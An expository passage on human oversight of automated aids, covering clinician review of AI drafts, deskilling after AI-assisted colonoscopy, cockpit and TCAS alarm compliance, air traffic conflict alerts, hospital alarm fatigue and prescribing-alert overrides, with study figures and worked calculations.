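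Hospitals that use the share of edited drafts to measure review can be misled. A doctor may read a draft carefully and leave it unedited because she sees nothing wrong, or she may rewrite the greeting without checking the medical content. A better test is to plant a few known errors and count how many of them staff correct, as Biro and colleagues did.

Notes may be harder to check than messages. If an AI system drafts a note from a consultation and leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, nothing on the page looks wrong. The doctor has to remember the conversation to notice the omission, and her memory gets worse the longer she waits to review the note. By the end of the day, the draft may be the best record she has, with no independent information to check it against.

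### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

A doctor can catch a tool's mistake only if she could have found the right answer without it or knows where to look it up. Regular use might weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked for signs of this at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

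The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused this drop, doctors may become less able to check its work. The system doesn't mark every growth, and a doctor who is used to waiting for a mark may be worse at finding the ones it misses. The drop would also affect patients whenever the system was out of order.

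But the study was observational, and other changes could explain the result. The two periods had different patients, who were not randomly assigned. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped rule this out.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with this much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen, or paid less attention when they knew the AI was off. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out, and it did not measure how often they caught growths that the AI had missed. That would be the most direct test of whether they could still check the AI's work.

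## False alarms and the response to cockpit warnings

Most cockpit hazards are rare, so a warning system can detect nearly all of them and still give mostly false alarms. In laboratory experiments, people respond more slowly to an alarm that is often false. It is less clear that this effect explains how pilots and air traffic controllers respond to real warnings.

### Why most alarms can be false

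Suppose a cockpit system assesses every aircraft that passes nearby and warns the crew if one seems to be on a collision course. The share of its warnings that are true, or its positive predictive value, depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that set off the alarm.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe situations that set it off.
- The base rate is the share of all situations that are hazardous.

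True alarms make up sensitivity × base rate of all situations, and false alarms make up false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). The positive predictive value is therefore

sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the sensitivity is 95%, the false-positive rate 5% and the base rate 1%, this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. The table shows what happens to the same detector as the hazard becomes rarer:

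| Base rate | Hazards in 100,000 situations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The share of hazards a system catches is different from the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and has a false-positive rate of about 5%. If hazards are present in 0.1% of cases, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half its alarms to be true.

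At a base rate of 1%, the warning system stays silent in 94,100 of 100,000 situations and misses a hazard in only 50 of those. A pilot would therefore be right to trust its silence almost completely but to doubt any one alarm.

### Choosing the threshold

A detector usually measures something continuous, such as how close two aircraft will come, and sounds when the reading crosses a threshold. Safe and dangerous situations can produce similar readings, so the designer has to choose which error to make more often. These are three possible thresholds for the detector above, at a base rate of 1%:

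| Threshold | Hazards caught, of 1,000 | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds easily | 990 | 10 | 16,600 | 6% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Sounds rarely | 800 | 200 | 710 | 53% |

(The figures assume that readings in safe and dangerous situations follow bell curves of the same width.)

Moving from the middle threshold to the most sensitive one catches 40 more hazards and adds about 11,650 false alarms, or about 290 for each additional hazard caught. That seems worthwhile if a missed hazard could lead to a collision, and designers of safety systems usually prefer false alarms to misses.

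But the calculation assumes that crews respond equally well at every threshold. If they acted on 98% of true alarms at the middle setting and 90% at the sensitive one, they would deal with about 93% of hazards at the middle setting and 89% at the sensitive one. The sensitive setting would then be more dangerous, even though the detector misses fewer hazards. A designer can reduce both misses and false alarms only by improving the detector, for example by giving it better information.

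### What each kind of error does to behaviour

Under Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make alarms less believable, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less believable. If a system gives many false alarms but never misses, the false alarms should not change what people do while it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report they published as a journal article the following year, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out whether its value had left an allowed range, which changed every 30 seconds. This happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, and three groups had an automated voice alert:

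- The perfect alert caught all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials.
- The miss-prone alert gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures.

Both imperfect alerts were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm-prone alert was right 56% of the time when it sounded and always right when it stayed silent. The miss-prone alert was always right when it sounded and right 56% of the time when it stayed silent.

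| | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alarms accepted | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted | None occurred | 35% | None occurred |
| Correct silences accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Failures missed when the alert stayed silent | None occurred | None occurred | 5% |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students still accepted most true alarms but took about four times as long to do so, presumably because they read the gauge first. Misses did not reduce compliance.

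The surprising result came from the tracking task, where Dixon and colleagues measured how far the target strayed early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone alert and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that could be due to chance. Both were worse than having no alert. They reported 98 for no alert and 131 for the perfect alert but wrote that the perfect alert seemed to help, so these two figures may be swapped. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert were apparently watching the gauge even while the alert was silent, when they had no need to. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance.

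This conclusion is uncertain because students may have had another reason to look at the gauge. The false-alarm-prone alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could expect an alarm within seconds and might have looked early to help her check it, rather than because she distrusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that these students responded more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster. However, students could have looked early and still checked again when the alarm sounded.

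They also suggested that the frequent alarms interrupted people, or that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person can recognise a false alarm at once but may never learn about a miss. After enough obvious errors, she may decide that the system is bad at everything.

### Responding to some alarms and not others

People who can't tell true alarms from false ones often respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe are true, which psychologists call probability matching. In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, about nine in ten participants did this, and most of the others responded to all the alarms or none.

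Probability matching is a poor policy. Suppose a pilot knows that 16% of a system's alarms are true and responds to 16% of them at random. The middle threshold produces 950 true alarms, and she would act on about 150. If she acted on every alarm, she would deal with all 950 but also make 4,950 unnecessary manoeuvres. This is worthwhile if ignoring a real hazard is more than about five times as bad as manoeuvring for nothing. Otherwise, she should ignore every alarm. Responding to only some alarms can be better than both of these policies only if she has some way to choose the right ones.

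Checking lets people tell true alarms from false ones. When the alert was prone to false alarms, the students in Dixon's study responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, because they could read the gauge. Their overall response rate was 67%, not far above the 56% of alarms that were true, so on its own it could be mistaken for probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. The overall response rate is therefore a bad measure of how people cope with false alarms, and a hospital that counts how often doctors override alerts has the same problem.

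### Whether trust carries the effect

False alarms might reduce compliance by reducing trust, or people might learn when an alarm is worth acting on. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey argued that trust explains how false alarms affect compliance but not how misses affect reliance. In his experiment, 88 participants used a signalling system during a simulated flying task. The conclusion fits a proposal he made with colleagues that trust matters only where there is a clear choice and some risk. An alarm presents such a choice but silence usually doesn't, so a person may start checking the gauges more without considering whether she trusts the system.

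*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) supports this. In the experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Some versions of the 70% aid leaned towards false alarms and some towards misses. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable.

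Misses and false alarms reduced trust by a similar amount, on the Jian checklist and on all three bases of the Chancey scale. But people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts. According to Yamani's (2025) slides, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, presented while the paper was under review, trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance.

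The equal trust scores matter most to anyone who uses trust questionnaires to judge safety. Two crews with different warning systems could report the same trust in them, even if one crew hesitated over alarms and the other watched its instruments too closely to do anything else.

The experiment also makes it more likely that false alarms damaged reliance in Dixon's study because they were so noticeable, though the two tasks differed too much for this to be certain. Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. A person who sees an error every few minutes learns about it quickly, but an airline pilot may go years before seeing a second one.

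### Ground-proximity warnings

Ground-proximity warning systems came into wide use on airliners in the 1970s. The early ones used a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it, and sounded an alarm if that height was shrinking too fast. They could not detect a mountain ahead, so a crew flying towards steep ground might have only a few seconds' warning. A crew on a safe approach could also set off the alarm by crossing a ridge.

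Pilots flying in cloud had little to check a ground-proximity warning against, and working out whether it was true used up the time they needed to climb. In 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 hit hills while approaching Madrid after its ground-proximity warning had sounded. Investigators listed the crew's failure to follow the system's instructions for responding to the warning as one of the contributing factors. But the crew were also badly mistaken about where they were, and pilots can easily doubt a warning that contradicts what they firmly believe, even if they have never heard a false one. The accident therefore does not show that earlier false alarms caused the crew's failure to respond as instructed.

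In the late 1990s, airlines began installing systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain. These systems look ahead along the flight path, so they can warn much earlier and are less likely to sound when the ground rises harmlessly below. In terms of the threshold table, the extra information reduces both misses and false alarms. Many systems also show the terrain on a cockpit display, so pilots can see high ground before the alarm sounds and are less likely to be surprised by it.

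The newer systems still make mistakes if the map is out of date or the aircraft's computed position is wrong, but a crew in cloud should climb first and look for the error afterwards.

### Collision-avoidance advisories

Airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through signals from their transponders. It first issues a traffic advisory to alert the crew to a nearby aircraft. If the danger increases, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

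The collision avoidance system TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to two converging aircraft, but this coordination fails if one crew follows a different instruction. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. They descended, as did the crew of a Boeing 757 who were following their own TCAS instruction, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

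*Resolution advisories* (2025), from Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, requires pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system's advisories immediately, even against a controller's instruction. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been less consistent about pilots who can see the other aircraft. Its *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008) says pilots should respond despite any contradictory visual cue. But its *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) allows a crew not to respond if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can keep clear of it, or if responding would endanger the flight.

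#### How often pilots follow them correctly

The most recent detailed official figures come from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them. Because pilots need time to react, they judged compliance in two ways:

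| Time after the advisory | Measure | Flown correctly | Flown in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Strict | 38% | 34% |
| 8 seconds | Allows for reaction time | 55% | 1% |
| 12 seconds | Strict | 55% | 17% |
| 12 seconds | Allows for reaction time | 54% | 1% |

The summary of these results in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* leaves open which measure is better, but the strict one can fail pilots who respond correctly. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute when its pilot gets an instruction to level off. The pilot may take five seconds to respond and should then change the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 950 feet per minute, even though the pilot has done everything right. The strict measure probably counts many such aircraft as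 flying the wrong way. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends the measure that allows for reaction time.

The claim that a third of pilots do the opposite of what TCAS instructs is therefore probably wrong. But on either measure, pilots were correctly following only about 55% of advisories after 12 seconds. In many of the other cases they responded too weakly, and in some too strongly. Aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when crews followed the advisory correctly.

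#### Is this a cry-wolf effect?

False alarms might explain such low compliance. Most of the advisories (65%) were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. If the crew was about to level off anyway, there would have been no collision, and they may well have seen the advisory as unnecessary.

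Yet pilots followed level-off advisories better than any other common type. On the strict measure at eight seconds, they correctly flew 42% to 44% of them, compared with 22% of instructions to climb and 25% to descend. If doubts about false alarms were the main problem, one might expect pilots to follow level-off advisories less well than the others. Crews may accept levelling off more easily because they already planned to do it.

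Advisories are also too rare for pilots to get used to them. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years, so most pilots hear fewer alarms from this system in a career than the students in the laboratory heard in an hour. The same data included more than a million occasions when two aircraft were near each other, and TCAS issued an advisory on 1,084 of them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% would have issued about 50,000.

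Because advisories are rare, pilots also get little practice responding to them. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, which EUROCONTROL and IATA ran jointly, pilots train for some of the more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots who had failed to follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

#### The reasons pilots give

The survey of 3,800 pilots in 95 countries covered why pilots failed to comply, which Michalski and Drozdowski did not study. The most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Among advisories that pilots disregarded without a valid reason, this reason accounted for more than 70%.

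About 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory in the previous five years reported not following one. (A poster about the survey, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, gives 15% as the share of advisories instead.) In the radar data, pilots flew about 45% of advisories incorrectly, so one would expect many more pilots to report a failure. The gap could exist even if pilots answered honestly, because a pilot who climbed too gently would probably remember having followed the advisory, while the radar data would show that her response was too weak.

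A pilot who disregards an advisory because another aircraft is in sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft. It is also hard to judge by eye whether a distant aircraft is slightly above or below. Checking an advisory against independent information is usually good practice, but here the information is unreliable and the check takes time that the crew does not have. A crew that trusts its own eyes over the advisory can also undo the coordination between the aircraft.

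Some pilots prevent false alarms by limiting the warnings a system can give. TCAS has a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions to climb or descend. Pilots sometimes select it briefly when landing beside another aircraft on a parallel runway, to avoid instructions to move away from an aircraft they can see. They can easily forget to switch back. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) were in this mode for at least five minutes at higher altitudes. They attributed most of these cases to the crew selecting the wrong mode, though some came from technical faults.

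### Air traffic controllers who ignored few real alerts

The best evidence against a cry-wolf effect in aviation comes from air traffic control. Controllers get an alert when the computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 495 alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58%.

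Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers more often failed to respond to alerts at centres with more false alerts. But they found no evidence that these controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alerting system did not need substantial changes.

This study has the great advantage of recording what professionals did at work. However, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on what appears to be nearly the same data, reports only five centres. With five, a correlation between false-alert rates and response times would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In addition, more than half the alerts were true, a much higher share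 than the 16% or 2% in the first table.

*Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. A controller has no reason to respond if they have already turned one of the aircraft or can see that the two will pass safely, so a lack of response does not necessarily indicate alarm fatigue.

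#### When almost every alert is false

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a conflict-alert system used by controllers in West Africa. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months in 2023 and found that only two were valid. The false-alarm share was therefore 99.4%, although the paper gives it as 99.9% and 99.99%.

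The rarity of conflicts only partly explained the false alerts. In 229 of them, the system drew two tracks for one aircraft, one from radar and one from the position the aircraft broadcast, and warned that the two would collide. In another 29, there was no real aircraft. The other 55 involved two aircraft that were far enough apart.

Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed these alerts because there were so many. Nineteen also reported a higher workload. Nobody recorded an incident, but there were only two valid alerts in 11 months, too few to show much about how the seven would respond to a real conflict. The seven controllers' answers still suggest that a high enough rate of false alarms can produce the disuse that Wickens and colleagues didn't find.

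### Independent information and mandatory rules

Independent information probably explains much of the difference between controllers and Dixon's students. A controller has both aircraft and their altitudes on her screen, and she looks for conflicts as part of her job. By the time an alert sounds, she may have already solved the problem. The alert is then a backup, and she can dismiss a false one with little more than a glance. The students also had a gauge to read, but it was hard to interpret and they had to leave another task to look at it.

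One finding by Wickens and colleagues only partly fits this explanation. When conflicts were harder to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more, as expected if they had a poorer picture of the situation themselves, but they complied with it less. Perhaps they needed longer to understand the problem, or were reluctant to move aircraft for a reason they couldn't see.

Mandatory response rules explain less, since pilots fly only about half of resolution advisories correctly despite having one of the strictest rules in aviation for them. Pilots might do worse without the rule, which gives them good reason to act without first deciding whether an advisory is true. But a rule doesn't give pilots practice at responding when startled, and nobody has tested how compliance changes when airlines introduce or remove one. ICAO advises Airbus operators to make more use of an autopilot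 mode that flies the avoidance manoeuvre, which makes the response depend less on the pilot's reaction.

The time available may matter more than either. A controller can often see a conflict developing minutes ahead, so she has time to check an alert before acting. A pilot has about five seconds to begin responding to a TCAS resolution advisory. She can use the earlier traffic advisory to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but once she gets a resolution advisory to climb, she should climb while she looks.

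## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

An airline pilot may go ten years without a collision-avoidance advisory, but an intensive care nurse can hear a bedside alarm every few minutes. If frequent false alarms make people less responsive to alarms, the effect should be easier to find in hospitals than in cockpits.

Hospital staff deal with two different kinds of warning. Bedside monitor alarms call a nurse, who may be with a patient in another room, while prescribing alerts interrupt a doctor who is already at the screen. Nurses often respond slowly to monitor alarms, and doctors dismiss most prescribing alerts, but it is much less certain that fatigue is the reason.

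### How often monitors sound

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two of these patients would hear about 16 an hour.

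Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, and found that 88.8% were false:

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
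| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow, abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

Movement, even brushing teeth, can disturb the electrical signal and cause a false alarm. One patient, whose signal was weak in most of the recording leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A true alarm may not need a response either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Including false alarms, the monitors gave roughly 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms for each episode that needed treatment.

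For this reason, many researchers count *actionable* alarms, which are correct and require a response. Some of the other alarms are avoidable. One patient with a persistent but known heart rhythm problem set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the monitor's settings.

### Whether nurses slow down

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children to test whether alarms that require no action change what nurses do (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). Half of the children were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Of the alarms about a child's condition, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on the ward were actionable.

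The researchers looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: observed median | Intensive care: model estimate | Ward: observed median | Ward: model estimate |
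|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The model estimates rise steadily in both places, but the observed medians on the ward do not. Nurses there answered half of the alarms in the busiest group within 8.3 minutes, faster than in the quietest group. The model's estimate is higher for the busiest group because some responses were very slow. Nurses answered 90% of alarms within 64 minutes in that group, compared with 25 minutes in the quietest.

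Bonafide and colleagues described their findings only as consistent with alarm fatigue, because they had too few nurses to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A nurse who is busy elsewhere all morning will respond slowly regardless of how many false alarms she has heard. She also can't fix a loose sensor, so her patient's monitor will give more false alarms. Her absence would then explain both the false alarms and the slow responses.

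Because the researchers counted alarms from the same child, a nurse may have responded more slowly after learning that this child's monitor was unreliable, rather than from being worn down by alarms in general. A better test of fatigue would be whether one child's alarms slow a nurse's response to another child's.

#### A larger study with a different result

Bonafide and colleagues later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives the total as 551 hours of video. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50 were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time in this study, which took account of several other influences. These did matter:

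| Nurses responded faster when | Median response | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes (more than two patients) |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| The child was on the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| An earlier alarm had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
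| No family was in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

Bonafide and colleagues suggested that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem. The table fits this well. Nurses responded faster to the most dangerous kind of alarm and to children who had already needed help, and they seem to have relied on parents to notice trouble.

The difference between new and experienced nurses is harder to interpret. Fatigue might build up over years, which a two-hour count of alarms could not detect, or experienced nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait. Comparing how quickly the two groups respond to actionable alarms would test these explanations, but 50 such alarms are too few for a reliable answer.

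*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from emergency departments at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. When there were more alarms, staff let the less serious ones wait longer. An extra 120 alarms an hour would add about one second to the time taken to confirm a high-severity alarm and about 25 seconds for a low-severity one. However, confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

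### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

If our intensive care nurse spent two minutes on each of her 16 alarms an hour, she would spend more than half her shift responding to them. While she attended to one patient's alarm, she would be away from the other patient.

In the larger Bonafide study, about one alarm in 235 was actionable. For a nurse who knew nothing else about an alarm, dropping everything to answer it would be worthwhile only if a late response to an actionable alarm were, on average, more than about 234 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. A late response to a cardiac arrest is far worse than that, but a late response to a child who needs to be repositioned probably isn't. It is therefore sensible for a nurse to run to a lethal-rhythm alarm but finish giving a drug before answering a low-priority one.

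Waiting can also be a cheap way to check. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. (The records don't show whether staff had helped the baby first.)

A nurse who expects 1% of her ward's alarms to need action has well-calibrated trust in them if 1% do. Telling her to trust the monitor more would make her judgement worse. Wong and colleagues, however, discuss alert fatigue as an example of too little trust.

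Ignoring alarms becomes dangerous when a nurse assumes that an urgent alarm is like most of the others. On the ward in the first Bonafide study, most alarms about a child's condition also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse who judged by the message alone could not tell a stopped heart from a loose sensor.

A patient's history can mislead a nurse too. If a sensor has been slipping off a child's finger all morning, the next alarm is probably false, but the slipping sensor doesn't make the child any less likely to get worse. The nurse has lost a source of information, so she has reason to look at the child more often or replace the sensor. Relying on a parent also has limits, since a parent may notice a child turning blue but not a dangerous heart rhythm.

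Alarm fatigue is worst when a nurse no longer notices an alarm, because she then makes no judgement about it. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. A US federal agency took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the death. The agency may be right, but it inferred a state of mind from a bad outcome, as many accident investigators do when they blame complacency.

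### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most prescribing alerts, going ahead with the order despite the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them.

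A clinician may be right to override an alert, because an alert can be accurate about a drug but unimportant for the particular patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged most alerts correct in content but many irrelevant to the patient. Poly and colleagues report that doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

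Many of the studies had pharmacists or doctors review a sample of overrides and decide whether each was appropriate:

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

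(These ranges come from the individual results that Poly and colleagues list. Some ranges in their abstract are different.)

Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but each study set its own criteria. The range from 0% to 84% for drug interactions may therefore reflect differences between reviewers' standards as much as differences between doctors. The results are clearest for allergy alerts, because reviewers in every study thought doctors were right to override most of them.

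Overrides of kidney alerts are more worrying, and a kidney alert might have saved our doctor's patient from the double dose of enoxaparin. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 kidney alerts. Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 55% of the kidney alerts. This estimate is rough because the sample came from only 35 of the 584 prescribers.

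*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. Reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

A hospital can't judge the danger to its patients from an override rate alone. If doctors override 95% of allergy alerts and 95% of those overrides are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss fewer than 5% of the alerts. If they override 60% of kidney alerts but only 30% of those overrides are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss 42% of the alerts.

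Averages also hide differences between alert levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software had an overall interception rate of 33%. It intercepted 97% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder.

### Overload or repetition?

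People who blame overrides on fatigue may mean that a doctor gets so many alerts at once that she can't pick out the important ones, or that she stops responding to an alert because she has seen it too often. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) called these explanations cognitive overload and desensitisation, and tested both on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

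The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so drug-alert acceptance could not fall much further.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Suppose a clinician who sees three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them. This is what the estimate implies for others:

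| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

If the extra reminders caused the drop, clinicians would accept fewer reminders in total after a fourth was added. They would also accept only 42 of the original 300 instead of 60, so a useful new reminder could do harm by making clinicians less likely to accept the others.

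Acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient in the same year. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a sign that alerts were uninformative, and therefore as part of overload.

Both results support the overload explanation, but the causation may partly run the other way. An ignored reminder may well come back at the next visit, while one the clinician acts on may not. Low acceptance would then produce more reminders and more repeats. The study also compared clinicians with one another and did not test whether a clinician's acceptance changes when she starts getting more reminders. And clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain if every extra alert adds to the overload.

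Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured workload by patients and visits per year. A part-time clinician may have few visits a year and still be rushed in each one.

#### Is there evidence of desensitisation?

If clinicians get used to a particular alert, they should accept it less often as the months pass. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to check this. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the clinicians were already getting thousands of alerts a year and may have become desensitised to alerts in general before the new ones appeared.

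An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

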